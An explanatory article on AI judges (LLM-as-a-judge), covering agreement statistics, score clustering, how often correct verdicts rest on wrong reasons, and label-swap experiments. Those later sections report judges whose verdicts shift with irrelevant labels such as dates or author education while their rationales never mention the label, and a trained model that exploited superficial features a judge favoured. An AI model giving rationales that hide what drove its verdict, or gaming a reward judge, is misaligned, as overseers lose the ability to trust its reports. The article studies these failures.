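# Why AI judges struggle to explain their evaluations in detail, and the case for combining AI and human evaluation

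## What is an AI judge, and what is its explanation for?

An AI judge is a language model instructed or trained to evaluate a piece of work, such as another model's answer, a student's essay or a computer program. The method is also called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model) or automated grading. The judge gives a verdict, which can be a score, a label or a choice between two answers, and usually adds a rationale, a written explanation of the verdict. AI developers use these judges to test and train their models, and some education software uses them to mark essays, mostly because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

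*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the method to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues tried GPT-4 as a substitute for people in rating chatbots' answers. Two years later, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) pointed to thousands of papers on the method.

### From prompt to verdict

Inspect, the testing software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes a fairly typical judge, which UK AISI's documentation page *Model Grading* describes. The software fills in a template with the question, the answer under evaluation, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and instructions for the judge to reason in writing and then end with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A search pattern extracts the last grade in the text, because an earlier one may be part of the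 reasoning or come from an answer that includes its own grade of C. If the pattern finds no grade, the item goes unscored and is left out of the average, and according to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* there is no automatic second attempt. The results therefore hold one letter per scored answer, whatever reasoning the judge wrote.

Other judges compare two answers instead of scoring one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) re-examined Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts that uses this method. For each prompt, the judge compares two models' answers and picks one of five labels, from a strong preference for one answer, through a tie, to a strong preference for the other. Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, so the benchmark runs every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time.

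A rubric, which is a written list of criteria with the points each can earn, breaks the task up further. In the reference set-up of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, the judge gets one criterion at a time and returns true or false. Criterion k has a weight w_k, and the score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights:

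score = Σ w_k · [criterion k met] / Σ max(w_k, 0)

If an answer meets criteria worth 5 and 3 points but misses one worth 2, it scores 8/10. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, so an answer loses points for meeting it.

An AI judge can give its rationale before or after its verdict. A language model writes text piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, so the rationale can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Zhang and colleagues used judges of both kinds to train small models. Judges that gave the verdict first produced the best-scoring model in 12 of 16 settings, though many of the margins were no larger than the spread between repeated runs. They tentatively suggest that when a weak judge writes a mistaken critique first, the mistake carries over into its verdict. Critiques written after the verdict also matched it better in seven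 of eight settings, as one would expect of text written to justify a decision already made. These results don't show whether either kind of rationale describes what actually led to the verdict.

### Agreement with people

Researchers usually test a judge by having people label the same items and counting how often the two sets of labels match. This can make the judge look better than it is. Suppose people label 100 answers and find 90 acceptable and 10 faulty. A judge that passes every answer agrees with them 90% of the time. A judge with a slight ability to tell good answers from bad might flag six, three that people rejected and three that they accepted. It would match the human labels on 87 acceptable answers and 3 faulty ones, so it would also score 90%, despite missing seven of the ten faults.

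Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each side uses each label. Then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

People accept 90% of the answers and the second judge accepts 94%, so by chance both would accept 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.846 of them and both would reject 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.006. The expected chance agreement, p_e, is therefore 0.852, and κ = 0.048 / 0.148, or about 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement. For the judge that accepts everything, p_e is 0.90 and κ is zero.

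Real judges show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa, though its size depends on the test. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges. On RewardBench, where the judge picks the better of two answers, the gap averaged about 10 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a raw agreement of 0.943 and a kappa of 0.879. On MT-Bench the gap was 34 to 41 points, and chance agreement, which they give as the reason, can't explain all of it. With three equally likely labels, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.78, but they report roughly 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out items that people rated as ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

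When one label is very rare, chance agreement comes close to 1, so a handful of disagreements can push kappa to zero or below. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their limits, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another that hardly ever occurred.

The human labels are also an unreliable standard. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that evaluation studies often give their annotators vague criteria, or none. A common remedy is to measure how well people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the average kappa between human annotators was 0.801, and 27 of 54 AI judges did about as well or slightly better. People can disagree much more on harder material. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces one Thai bar-exam answer that three examiners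 scored 1, 7 and 8. Three AI judges scored it between 5.5 and 6, which is close to the examiners' average but not to any individual examiner's score.

All these tests concern the verdict. A judge can pass every one of them with a rationale that is wrong from start to finish.

### What a score leaves out

Scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave a 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 cases, though some of those answers no doubt deserved it. Changing only the range of allowed numbers also moved 14.2% of the scores by more than 10 points, after conversion to a 100-point scale. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, for example, the judge's most frequent score was 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100.

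When scores cluster, it is hard to tell good work from better work. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) took pairs of answers in which GPT-4 had preferred one to the other, and had 12 judges score each answer separately. On a five-point scale, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave both answers the same score in over 40% of the pairs.

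AI judges generally seem to use less of the scoring scale than people do, and where their scores fall on it depends on the judge and the material. The scores don't always cluster at the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both extremes, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges' scores on essay traits rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level for each one-level rise in the human score. Judges also differ in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave 12 judges the same Brazilian student essays. The harshest and most lenient were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, even though all 12 correlated about equally well with the human scores.

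An AI judge's verdicts can also vary between runs. Yorke repeated an identical Arena-Hard set-up with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, the setting that should make a model's output as repeatable as possible. The total moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, loss or tie) changed. Most of the changes were on close calls and cancelled out in the total, so the total is still useful for ranking two models, but the verdict on a particular answer is less reliable. When judges gave only a label, 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when they reasoned first. Under the default criteria, the label-only judges also called far more ties (43.5% compared with 18.5%).

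Averaging over many runs removes this noise but not the judge's errors. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but had the strongest bias towards one answer position of all the judges they tested. So a score of "4 out of 5" means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it, on what scale, and whether that judge would give it again. Even then, the reader can't tell from the score what is wrong with the work.

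### Three uses of a rationale

The person whose work is judged wants to know what to fix, and a true explanation may still serve that purpose poorly. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) looks at explanations of denied requests, including requests denied on several grounds. If the explanation names only one of those grounds, the requester can fix that one and be refused again. Three AI judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations of such denials as correct or nearly correct, but their ratings barely distinguished the explanations that would have got the request approved from those that wouldn't.

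An overseer, the person responsible for the judge's verdicts, wants to check them without redoing the whole evaluation. To help, the judge's rationale must contain claims the overseer can check against the work, and it must give the factors that determined the verdict. If it leaves those factors out, the overseer is checking a justification that may not reflect how the judge reached the score, and learns little about how the judge will evaluate the next item.

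The remaining use of an explanation is as a training signal. A generative reward model is an AI judge that writes a rationale before its verdict, and its verdicts are then used to train another model. The rationale affects the training through the verdict, and perhaps no person ever reads it. A model can also use the judge's critique to revise its answer, which improved answers in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. However, such success is weak evidence that the judgements are good. In the same experiments, ratings from 0 to 10 trained better models than true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate.

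### Six qualities of a good explanation

Here is an invented paragraph from a report to a town council:

> In January 2025 the town lowered the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Injuries on the road fell from 12 in 2024 to 6 in 2025, a drop of 60 per cent. The lower limit therefore prevented six injuries, and the council should extend it to every road in the town.

Two judges each give it 2 out of 5 for the soundness of its argument. The first writes:

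> The paragraph addresses a relevant topic in clear language, but the analysis lacks depth and would benefit from stronger evidence. It does not say when the limit changed. The author could also consider a wider range of perspectives and vary the sentence structure.

The second writes:

> The paragraph credits the new limit with the whole fall from 12 injuries to 6, but it compares one road over two years and gives no figures for roads where the limit stayed the same. The proposal to extend the limit everywhere depends on that claim. The percentage is also wrong, because a fall from 12 to 6 is 50 per cent. The dates and counts are at least clear enough to check, which keeps the score above 1.

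A rationale is correct if what it asserts is true. The first one isn't, since the paragraph does give the date. A rationale is specific if it names a particular fault or strength. Under the test in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a rationale fails if it offers only generic statements, such as that one answer is more accurate or more complete, without naming a substantive difference. "Lacks depth" would fit almost any paragraph. Importance depends on which faults the rationale picks. The missing comparison with other roads matters a great deal when judging whether a speed limit prevented injuries, while sentence structure barely matters.

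The second rationale is also backed by evidence, because it cites the figures its objections rest on, and a reader can check the arithmetic in a few seconds. It is complete, or nearly so, since someone who addressed every point in it would have a much sounder paragraph. A rationale that mentioned only the percentage would be correct, specific and backed by evidence, but it would miss the main fault.

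Unlike the other properties, faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone. A rationale is faithful if it reports what actually drove the verdict, and finding that out takes experiments on the judge. In the examples above, the second judge may have given a 2 because the paragraph was short, and then written a good justification for it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes a procedure to make this less likely: the judge first collects notes with quoted passages, then scores using only those notes, which it can no longer edit. The general rubric for explanations in *Rubrik's Cube*, by Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), leaves out faithfulness because it concerns the inner workings of AI models.

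Current judges write as much as anyone asks for, and usually more, so length is not the difficulty. When Galvan-Sosa and colleagues applied their rubric to explanations by people and by six language models, the models' weak explanations failed mainly because they were not concise, and only rarely because of word choice or cohesion. The author could read three pages in the same vein as the first rationale above and still not learn about the 60 per cent.

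## How often is an AI judge right for the wrong reasons?

An AI judge that picks the better of two answers has a 50% chance of being right by guessing. Suppose it can tell which answer is better in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest. It will agree with the human label 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts (25 out of 75) will be luck. If it writes a rationale every time, its reasons for the lucky verdicts may have little to do with why people preferred the answer. Real judges probably don't guess blindly. They can use cues that tend to accompany better answers, such as length or neat formatting, and a judge that relies on these can score well above 50% without identifying what made the answer better.

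In February 2026, two research groups published measures of how often an AI judge is right for the wrong reasons. Both measures compare the judge's rationale with a reference set of reasons. One counts how many of those reasons the judge found, and the other checks whether it found the decisive one.

### How many of the experts' reasons does the judge find?

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures rationale consistency, the share of human experts' separate reasons that also appear in an AI judge's list of reasons. The group, led by Alibaba's Qwen team, started with HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers to the same request and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the explanations into single points and removed vague remarks, duplicates and points on which the experts contradicted each other. It also removed praise, because its instructions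 were to keep only faults that someone could correct. The resulting benchmark has 1,000 comparisons from general conversation, coding, science and multilingual tasks, with three to seven points each (4.4 on average).

The judge sees the same two answers and lists five reasons, the most important first, before giving its verdict. Another model then compares the two lists. It gives each pairing of a human reason i with a judge's reason j a score s_ij between 0 and 1. A full match on the point and its evidence earns 1. The score is 0 if the judge missed the point, contradicted it or made it only in general terms. Each reason can belong to at most one pair, so a single broad reason can't earn credit for several points. For comparison k, the program takes the set of pairs π with the highest total, and then averages over all N comparisons:

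S_k = max over π of Σ s_ij

rationale consistency = (1/N) · Σ S_k / (number of human reasons in comparison k)

One comparison involved a story with characters from the *Naruto* series. The experts listed three faults in the weaker answer, the first being that it confusingly named a dragon Hinata, which was already another character's name. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the correct verdict, but it mentioned the "Hinata dragon" without explaining why the name was a problem, and received 0.25 points. Its other reasons, such as one answer having a better plot, received none, so its consistency on this item was 0.25/3, or 8.3%. A version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same verdict and found all three faults.

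Wang and colleagues' main example is a request for advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wanted the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a limit of 100 characters. Answer A was a set of slogans with hashtags. Answer B gave three labelled options under a heading which announced that they were under 100 characters. The experts preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, but the models' reasons differed:

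| Experts' reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement | missed | missed |
| A goes over 100 characters | missed | found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | found |
| Rationale consistency | 0/4 | 3/4 |

According to o3-mini, B was better because it announced that it kept to the limit, used emojis and labelled its options clearly. The model treated B's heading as proof that B met the limit instead of counting the characters. Counting does support the experts, but only narrowly, since A's first slogan has about 120 characters with its hashtags and about 95 without them.

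The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons. Judges with similar accuracy could differ widely in consistency. o3-mini's consistency was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was well below Gemini 3 Pro's.

Wang and colleagues call a correct label with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, the phrase usually means that a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. This test provides no evidence about whether o3-mini has such goals. Weak reasoning is enough to explain why a judge would praise emojis and not count characters.

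The figure of 0.4 is also hard to interpret because each checklist pools the comments of several people. For example, the checklist for an item about a user's claim that Margaret Thatcher hypnotised a minister lists three faults: an unsupported statement, a failure to reject the false claim and an irrelevant digression. In the comments reproduced by Wang and colleagues, one of the three evaluators raised only the unsupported statement, and another raised that and the digression. Neither would have scored above two-thirds on the checklist they had helped to write. The 0.4 should therefore be compared with what a careful person would score under the same rules, which may be well below 1.

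A judge also loses some credit under those rules. If two of its five reasons describe what the better answer did well, they will usually earn nothing, since the checklist contains only faults. Five reasons can't fully cover a checklist of six or seven faults, and a judge may spot a real fault that none of the annotators mentioned. A fairer test would have experts assess each of the judge's points on its merits, as some studies of AI peer review do.

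The ranking of the judges seems more reliable than their absolute scores. When Wang and colleagues replaced the Qwen model that compared the lists with DeepSeek-R1, the results hardly changed (R² = 0.983). They also ran the test on 207 creative-writing comparisons with different annotators, whose lists included strengths as well as faults. The models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), though Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first. So there is decent evidence that o3's reasons are closer to the experts' than o3-mini's are, but much less evidence that the best judges miss 60% of what a careful person would notice.

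### How often does a correct verdict miss the main reason?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, look only at the verdicts that a judge got right. Their measure, spurious correctness, is the share of these whose rationale misses the reference reason:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts whose rationale fails the check / all correct verdicts

In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One answer offers sympathy, then suggests a few steps in a bulleted list. The other explains the physiology of stage fright and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but the reason it gives is that bullet points are easy to scan. The reference reason is that this answer is kind to someone who is upset. A judge that mainly rewarded bullet points would presumably have preferred the other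 answer if that one had contained the list.

Gemini-3-Pro does the checking. It extracts from the reference the factors that decide the comparison, looks for them in the judge's rationale, and passes or fails the rationale as a whole. There is no partial credit, and leaving out a minor point does no harm. Lai and colleagues ran the check on three sets of comparisons, including HelpSteer3, for which Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references by combining the human annotators' comments. These are the HelpSteer3 results for 14 of the judges, in per cent:

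| Judge | Correct verdicts | Spurious correctness | Correct verdict and correct reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5-thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 66.0 |
| GPT-5-chat | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, chat | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
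| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 72.5 | 34.9 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 72.8 | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

These judges are similarly accurate, with all of them right between 72% and 80% of the time, but their rates of spurious correctness range from under 6% to 59%. In 1,000 comparisons, GPT-5-chat would give about 775 correct verdicts, roughly 160 of them for the wrong reason. RRM-32B, a model built specifically for judging, would give about 747 correct verdicts, roughly 440 of them for the wrong reason. The two models' accuracy differs by less than three percentage points, but GPT-5-chat would be right for the right reason twice as often.

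Guessing can't account for the highest of these rates. The guessing judge at the start of this section was right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts were lucky guesses. RRM-32B is equally accurate, but the share of its correct verdicts that rest on wrong reasons is nearly twice as high. Either it relies on cues that correlate with human preferences, or the check wrongly fails some of its rationales, and probably both are partly true.

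More reasoning before the verdict usually helps. Lai and colleagues tested four models with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before its answer. On HelpSteer3, thinking lowered the rate for GPT-5 (from 20.5% to 11.7%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 15.7% to 12.5%) and Qwen3-4B (from 44.8% to 34.9%). But it raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three benchmarks, from 24.9% to 29.5% on HelpSteer3, from 13.9% to 18.9% on RewardBench 2 and from 24.0% to 26.2% on PPE-Preference. DeepSeek's verdicts became slightly more accurate on all three, so a developer who tested only the verdicts would have counted thinking as an improvement and missed that the explanations had got worse.

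The rates in the table are not all equally trustworthy. Gemini-3-Pro's 5.6% is not an independent result, because the same model wrote the references and graded the rationales. The problem is worse on RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, which come with labels but no human reasons. For these, Gemini-3-Pro was shown which answer was correct and wrote the reference reason itself. Its rates as a judge were then 1.7% and 1.6%. Its verdicts on PPE-Preference were right only 62.7% of the time, less often than most other judges', so its low rate there mainly reflects agreement with its own references rather than skill at the benchmark. Gemini-2.5-Pro, from the same developer, may share some of the advantage.

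Lai and colleagues report that they validated Gemini-3-Pro's grading against human annotators. They also had other models grade the same rationales. GPT-OSS-120B came closest to Gemini-3-Pro's decisions, with an F1 score of 83.5 on HelpSteer3, where 100 would be complete agreement. A different grader could therefore change the other judges' rates by a few points, so the gap between 11.7% and 12.5% means little.

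Another objection is that people can have different good reasons for the same preference. Lai and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that strong judges rarely fail the check, which suggests that most comparisons have one main reason and that capable models find it. This reply is a little circular, since strong models might agree with Gemini-3-Pro because they learned from similar data. Still, valid alternative reasons can explain at most 11.7% of GPT-5-thinking's correct verdicts, and it is hard to see why RRM-32B would give five times as many. The low rates in the table could be too high or too low, but most of the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real.

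There is also some evidence that the measure predicts how well a judge works for training other models. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues used each to train a small model, rewarding it for answers the judge preferred. The reward rose steadily with both judges. The model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on later tests, but the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed, presumably because it had learned to produce superficial features that the judge favored. Across all the judges they tried, the trained model's performance had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of comparisons in which the judge's verdict and reason were both correct, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These figures come from a small set of judges, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to do well on the measure, so the difference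 would probably be smaller with other judges.

The strongest models recover only about 40% of the experts' points, yet GPT-5-thinking gives the decisive reason in almost nine out of ten of its correct verdicts. Part of the difference is that Wang and colleagues also count comparisons in which the verdict was wrong. Most of it probably arises because rationale consistency measures how many of the experts' points a judge recovers, while Lai and colleagues check whether it gives the decisive reason. A judge could overlook the hashtags and the missing idea of playing in advance but still have a good reason for preferring B, having noticed that A never names the product and breaks the length limit. It would score 2 out of 4 on rationale consistency and would very likely pass Lai and colleagues' check.

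So a strong judge's rationale usually gives a good main reason and an incomplete list of faults. That may be enough for an overseer checking whether the verdict has a sound basis, but the author of the advertisement would fix only the two listed faults.

### Can a judge point to the evidence?

Both measures depend on an AI model to decide whether two pieces of text give the same reason. If the judge has to mark passages in a document instead, a program can calculate how much those passages overlap with the ones people marked.

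Saha and Mitra (2026), in *Fine Grained Evaluation of LLMs-as-Judges*, compared the text that models selected as relevant with the text that people had highlighted. They used a copy of Wikipedia from October 2008 and 120 search queries from two sets, one from 2009 and one from 2010. For each query, human assessors had highlighted "all, and only, relevant text" in the articles, which gave more than 10,000 pairs of a query and a relevant article. Saha and Mitra showed two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini, six worked examples and had them copy out the relevant parts of each article. Precision is the share of the model's selection that people had also highlighted, and recall is the share of the human highlights that the model selected. If people highlighted 200 words of an article and the model selected 500 words that included 150 of those, its precision would be 0.30 and its recall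 0.75.

On the 2009 queries, GPT-4.1 mini had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.71 with its best set of examples. Llama had a similar recall, 0.72, but a precision of 0.46, so more than half of what it selected was text that people had left unmarked. Its recall is less impressive because it selected more than half of the article in 81% of cases, and selecting everything gives a recall of 1. Precision tended to be lowest in long articles with only a short relevant passage, where a reader most needs help. It was also lower when the relevant text was in several separate places. GPT-4.1 mini's precision was 0.62 when there was one relevant passage and 0.50 when there were several.

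The models' verdicts did not reveal this. In a separate prompt, Saha and Mitra asked the models whether each article was relevant to the query. Llama accepted 90% of the relevant articles for the 2009 queries, but it accepted most of the irrelevant ones too. It correctly rejected only 30% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked near the top, and 48% of those ranked much further down. GPT-4.1 mini accepted only 61% of the relevant articles, yet its highlights were more precise than Llama's.

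The verdicts and the highlights came from separate prompts, so the highlights show whether a model can find the evidence, but not what it based a particular verdict on. Both models are also small and well behind current ones. Saha and Mitra tried GPT-5 and a DeepSeek reasoning model in preliminary experiments. They report that these models often failed to mark the exact passages and became less consistent as articles got longer, but they give no figures.

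### Can a judge name the right fault?

Another way to avoid arguing about which reasons count is to plant an error with a known cause. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) planted one type of error, a citation to a document that a later one had replaced. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet, because the official index lists which RFC replaced which and when. Each test item paired a question about which document specifies something on a given date with a short answer for the judge to review. In 48 of the answers, the cited document had already been replaced.

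The judge passes or flags the answer, and for each problem it chooses a reason from a fixed list (for example "replaced", "not yet published" or "content error"). It gets credit for catching the fault only if it names the cited document and gives "replaced" as the reason. A judge that flags the answer for a content error has noticed a problem but misidentified it.

When strong judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, they almost always gave the right reason for objecting to a faulty answer. GPT-5.5 objected to 46 of the 48 faulty answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 43, and both gave the right reason every time. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 38 and gave the right reason for 37. But in a pilot run where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers and gave the right reason for only 11.

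The judges' reasons also mattered when an answer had nothing wrong with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to 22 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, and Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19. Counting objections alone would have made both judges look bad at checking dates, but none of the objections was about whether the document was in force. Shah and colleagues suspect that the judges objected because the question used the older document's title.

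An appendix to the same paper reports a much larger gap. In an earlier study of Indian rooftop-solar regulations, Qwen 2.5 14B flagged 62% of the faulty answers and Gemma 4 26B flagged 76%, but they flagged only 33% and 24% for the right reason. Both are small open models, and the answer key was poor. Human reviewers reached a different outcome from the AI-built key on 18 of 60 candidate cases, which Shah and colleagues then dropped. The reviewers accepted only 57% of the supposedly correct answers they checked. A person applying the right-reason rule by hand agreed with the automatic scorer on 70% of replies, against a planned minimum of 95%. Shah and colleagues don't use the study as evidence for their conclusions. In the RFC test, Gemma 4 26B flagged 31 of the 48 faults and gave the right reason for all 31. If the large gap is real, it occurs on harder documents and isn't general to the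 model.

A judge can also pick the right reason from the list by coincidence. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 replaced documents and gave the correct reason, that a later document had replaced them. Much stronger judges did about as well. Shah and colleagues then moved the date in each question back to before the replacement existed, which made the same answers correct. Qwen still objected that 43 of the 48 were out of date. It was flagging old documents regardless of the date in the question, and "replaced" happened to be the right label for the first set. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to 5.

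The stronger judges passed that test but turned out to depend on something else. In practice, a judge that checks citations often gets a line from an amendment record stating whether the document is still in force. With a correct record, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 caught all 48 faults for the right reason, and Gemma caught 47. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced documents as in force, and left the texts of both documents in the prompt. These are the catches on those 24 faults:

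| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges made no comment on most of the faults they missed. Changing the record's line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, led them to catch only a few of those faults. The warning worked much better for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that had been updated, but not replaced, by a newer document.

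It was fairly reasonable for the judges to trust the record, since nothing in the original prompt suggested that it had gaps. When Shah and colleagues added an option for reporting a conflict between the record and the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it on 14 of the 24 faults, while the other judges rarely or never did. But with a complete record, a judge would have correctly written "replaced" whether it had compared the two documents or copied the record's answer. Shah and colleagues could tell which it had done only by changing what the judge was given and checking whether its verdict changed.

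## Does the explanation report what drove the verdict?

Suppose an AI judge compares two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The prompt labels the first answer as written in 1950 and the second as written in 2025. The judge picks the second and writes that it also explains why the sky isn't violet, a reason a physics teacher might give too. When the labels are swapped, the same judge picks the first answer and praises its simple language. Both explanations describe the answers accurately, but neither mentions the date, which decided the verdict.

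Most pairs of answers leave a judge this much room, because each answer has some real merit. If the judge names the right merit, a comparison with experts' reasons, like the one used to identify spurious correctness, can't catch the problem. To find out what drove the verdict, researchers have to change the input, as Shah and colleagues did in their test of citations, but this time in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict.

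### Swapping the labels

The test runs the judge twice on the same pairs of answers. In the first run, the first answer in every pair has one label (for example, written in 2025) and the second has another (written in 1950). The second run swaps the labels but keeps the answers, their order and the rest of the prompt the same. The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change between the runs. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label.

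Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers twice, with the "2025" and "1950" labels swapped between runs. It picks the first answer 65 times when that answer is labeled "2025" and 45 times when it is labeled "1950". The totals differ by only 20, but 26 verdicts changed, because 23 followed the "2025" label from the first answer to the second and 3 followed the "1950" label. Of the 200 rationales from the two runs, 10 mention a date, so the acknowledgment rate is 5%. If the judge had mentioned the date in both rationales for every pair whose verdict changed, and nowhere else, the rate would have been 26% (52 of 200). An acknowledgment rate therefore means little without the number of changed verdicts.

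Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) ran this test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *The Silent Judge*. They used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a dataset of answers from a Reddit forum, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a benchmark for judging creative writing. Besides the dates, they tried labels that attributed a text to a human, an expert, an AI model or an unknown source. They define the shift rate as the share of changed verdicts, but they report differences between totals, like the 20 in the example. These net figures can miss changes that cancel out, but they are arguably the better measure of a label's effect, because a judge's verdicts also vary between identical runs.

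GPT-4o picked the first explanation 72 times when it was labeled "2025" and 42 times when it was labeled "1950", a shift of 30 points. Gemini's totals were 58 and 42. For stories, the date label shifted GPT-4o's picks by 16 points and Gemini's by 4. Authorship labels had a larger effect on Gemini, which picked the first story 83 times when it was labeled as written by a human and the other as written by an AI model, and 61 times when the labels were swapped. Many of the other authorship effects were between 3 and 7 points, which could easily be noise in 100 pairs.

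None of the rationales in these runs mentioned a label. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness instead. The date could be a legitimate reason to mark an answer down, since a careful person might trust a scientific explanation from 1950 less. But that person could easily cite the answer's age as the reason, and GPT-4o never did.

### When judges do mention the label

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. GPT-4o's date results are the same in both papers, so they count as one finding. These are the net shifts and acknowledgment rates for the stories, with shifts in percentage points and mentions in per cent of rationales:

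| Judge | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 19 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 35 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 74 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 65 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 46 | 5.5 |

Qwen's preference for stories by "educated" authors is the most extreme result. Its verdict changed with the label in at least 74 of 100 pairs, while about 26 of its 200 rationales mentioned the label. Even if each mention came from a different pair with a changed verdict, about 48 pairs would remain in which the verdict changed and neither rationale mentioned education.

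On the factual explanations, two of the judges often mentioned the labels, despite the paper's title. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and education in 58%, while Qwen mentioned them in 57% and 76%. Both still favoured the newer label, with net shifts of 37 and 32 points. These rates cover all rationales, not just those for changed verdicts, so the rationales for changed verdicts may nearly all mention the labels, or only some may. The other four judges never mentioned the date and rarely mentioned education.

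A mention doesn't show that a label affected the verdict, either. Gemma referred to the author's ethnicity in 25% of its rationales for the factual explanations and Qwen in 46%, yet the net shifts were 0 and −3 points. The gender labels had little effect on any judge (between −6 and +4 points) and no rationale mentioned them, which is how a good judge should behave. So readers can't infer whether a label affected the verdict from whether the rationale mentions it.

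All six models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and a current judge might be less influenced by such labels or more likely to mention them in its explanations. Anyone using a newer judge can run the test on it with little effort.

### Hidden, reversed and meaningless labels

*Faithful or Fabricated?* puts the idea behind these tests in a causal form. A judge is cue-invariant if changing an irrelevant cue, with the texts held fixed, changes neither its verdicts nor the measurable properties of its rationales:

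P(verdict | texts, cue) = P(verdict | texts)

E[property of rationale | texts, cue] = E[property of rationale | texts]

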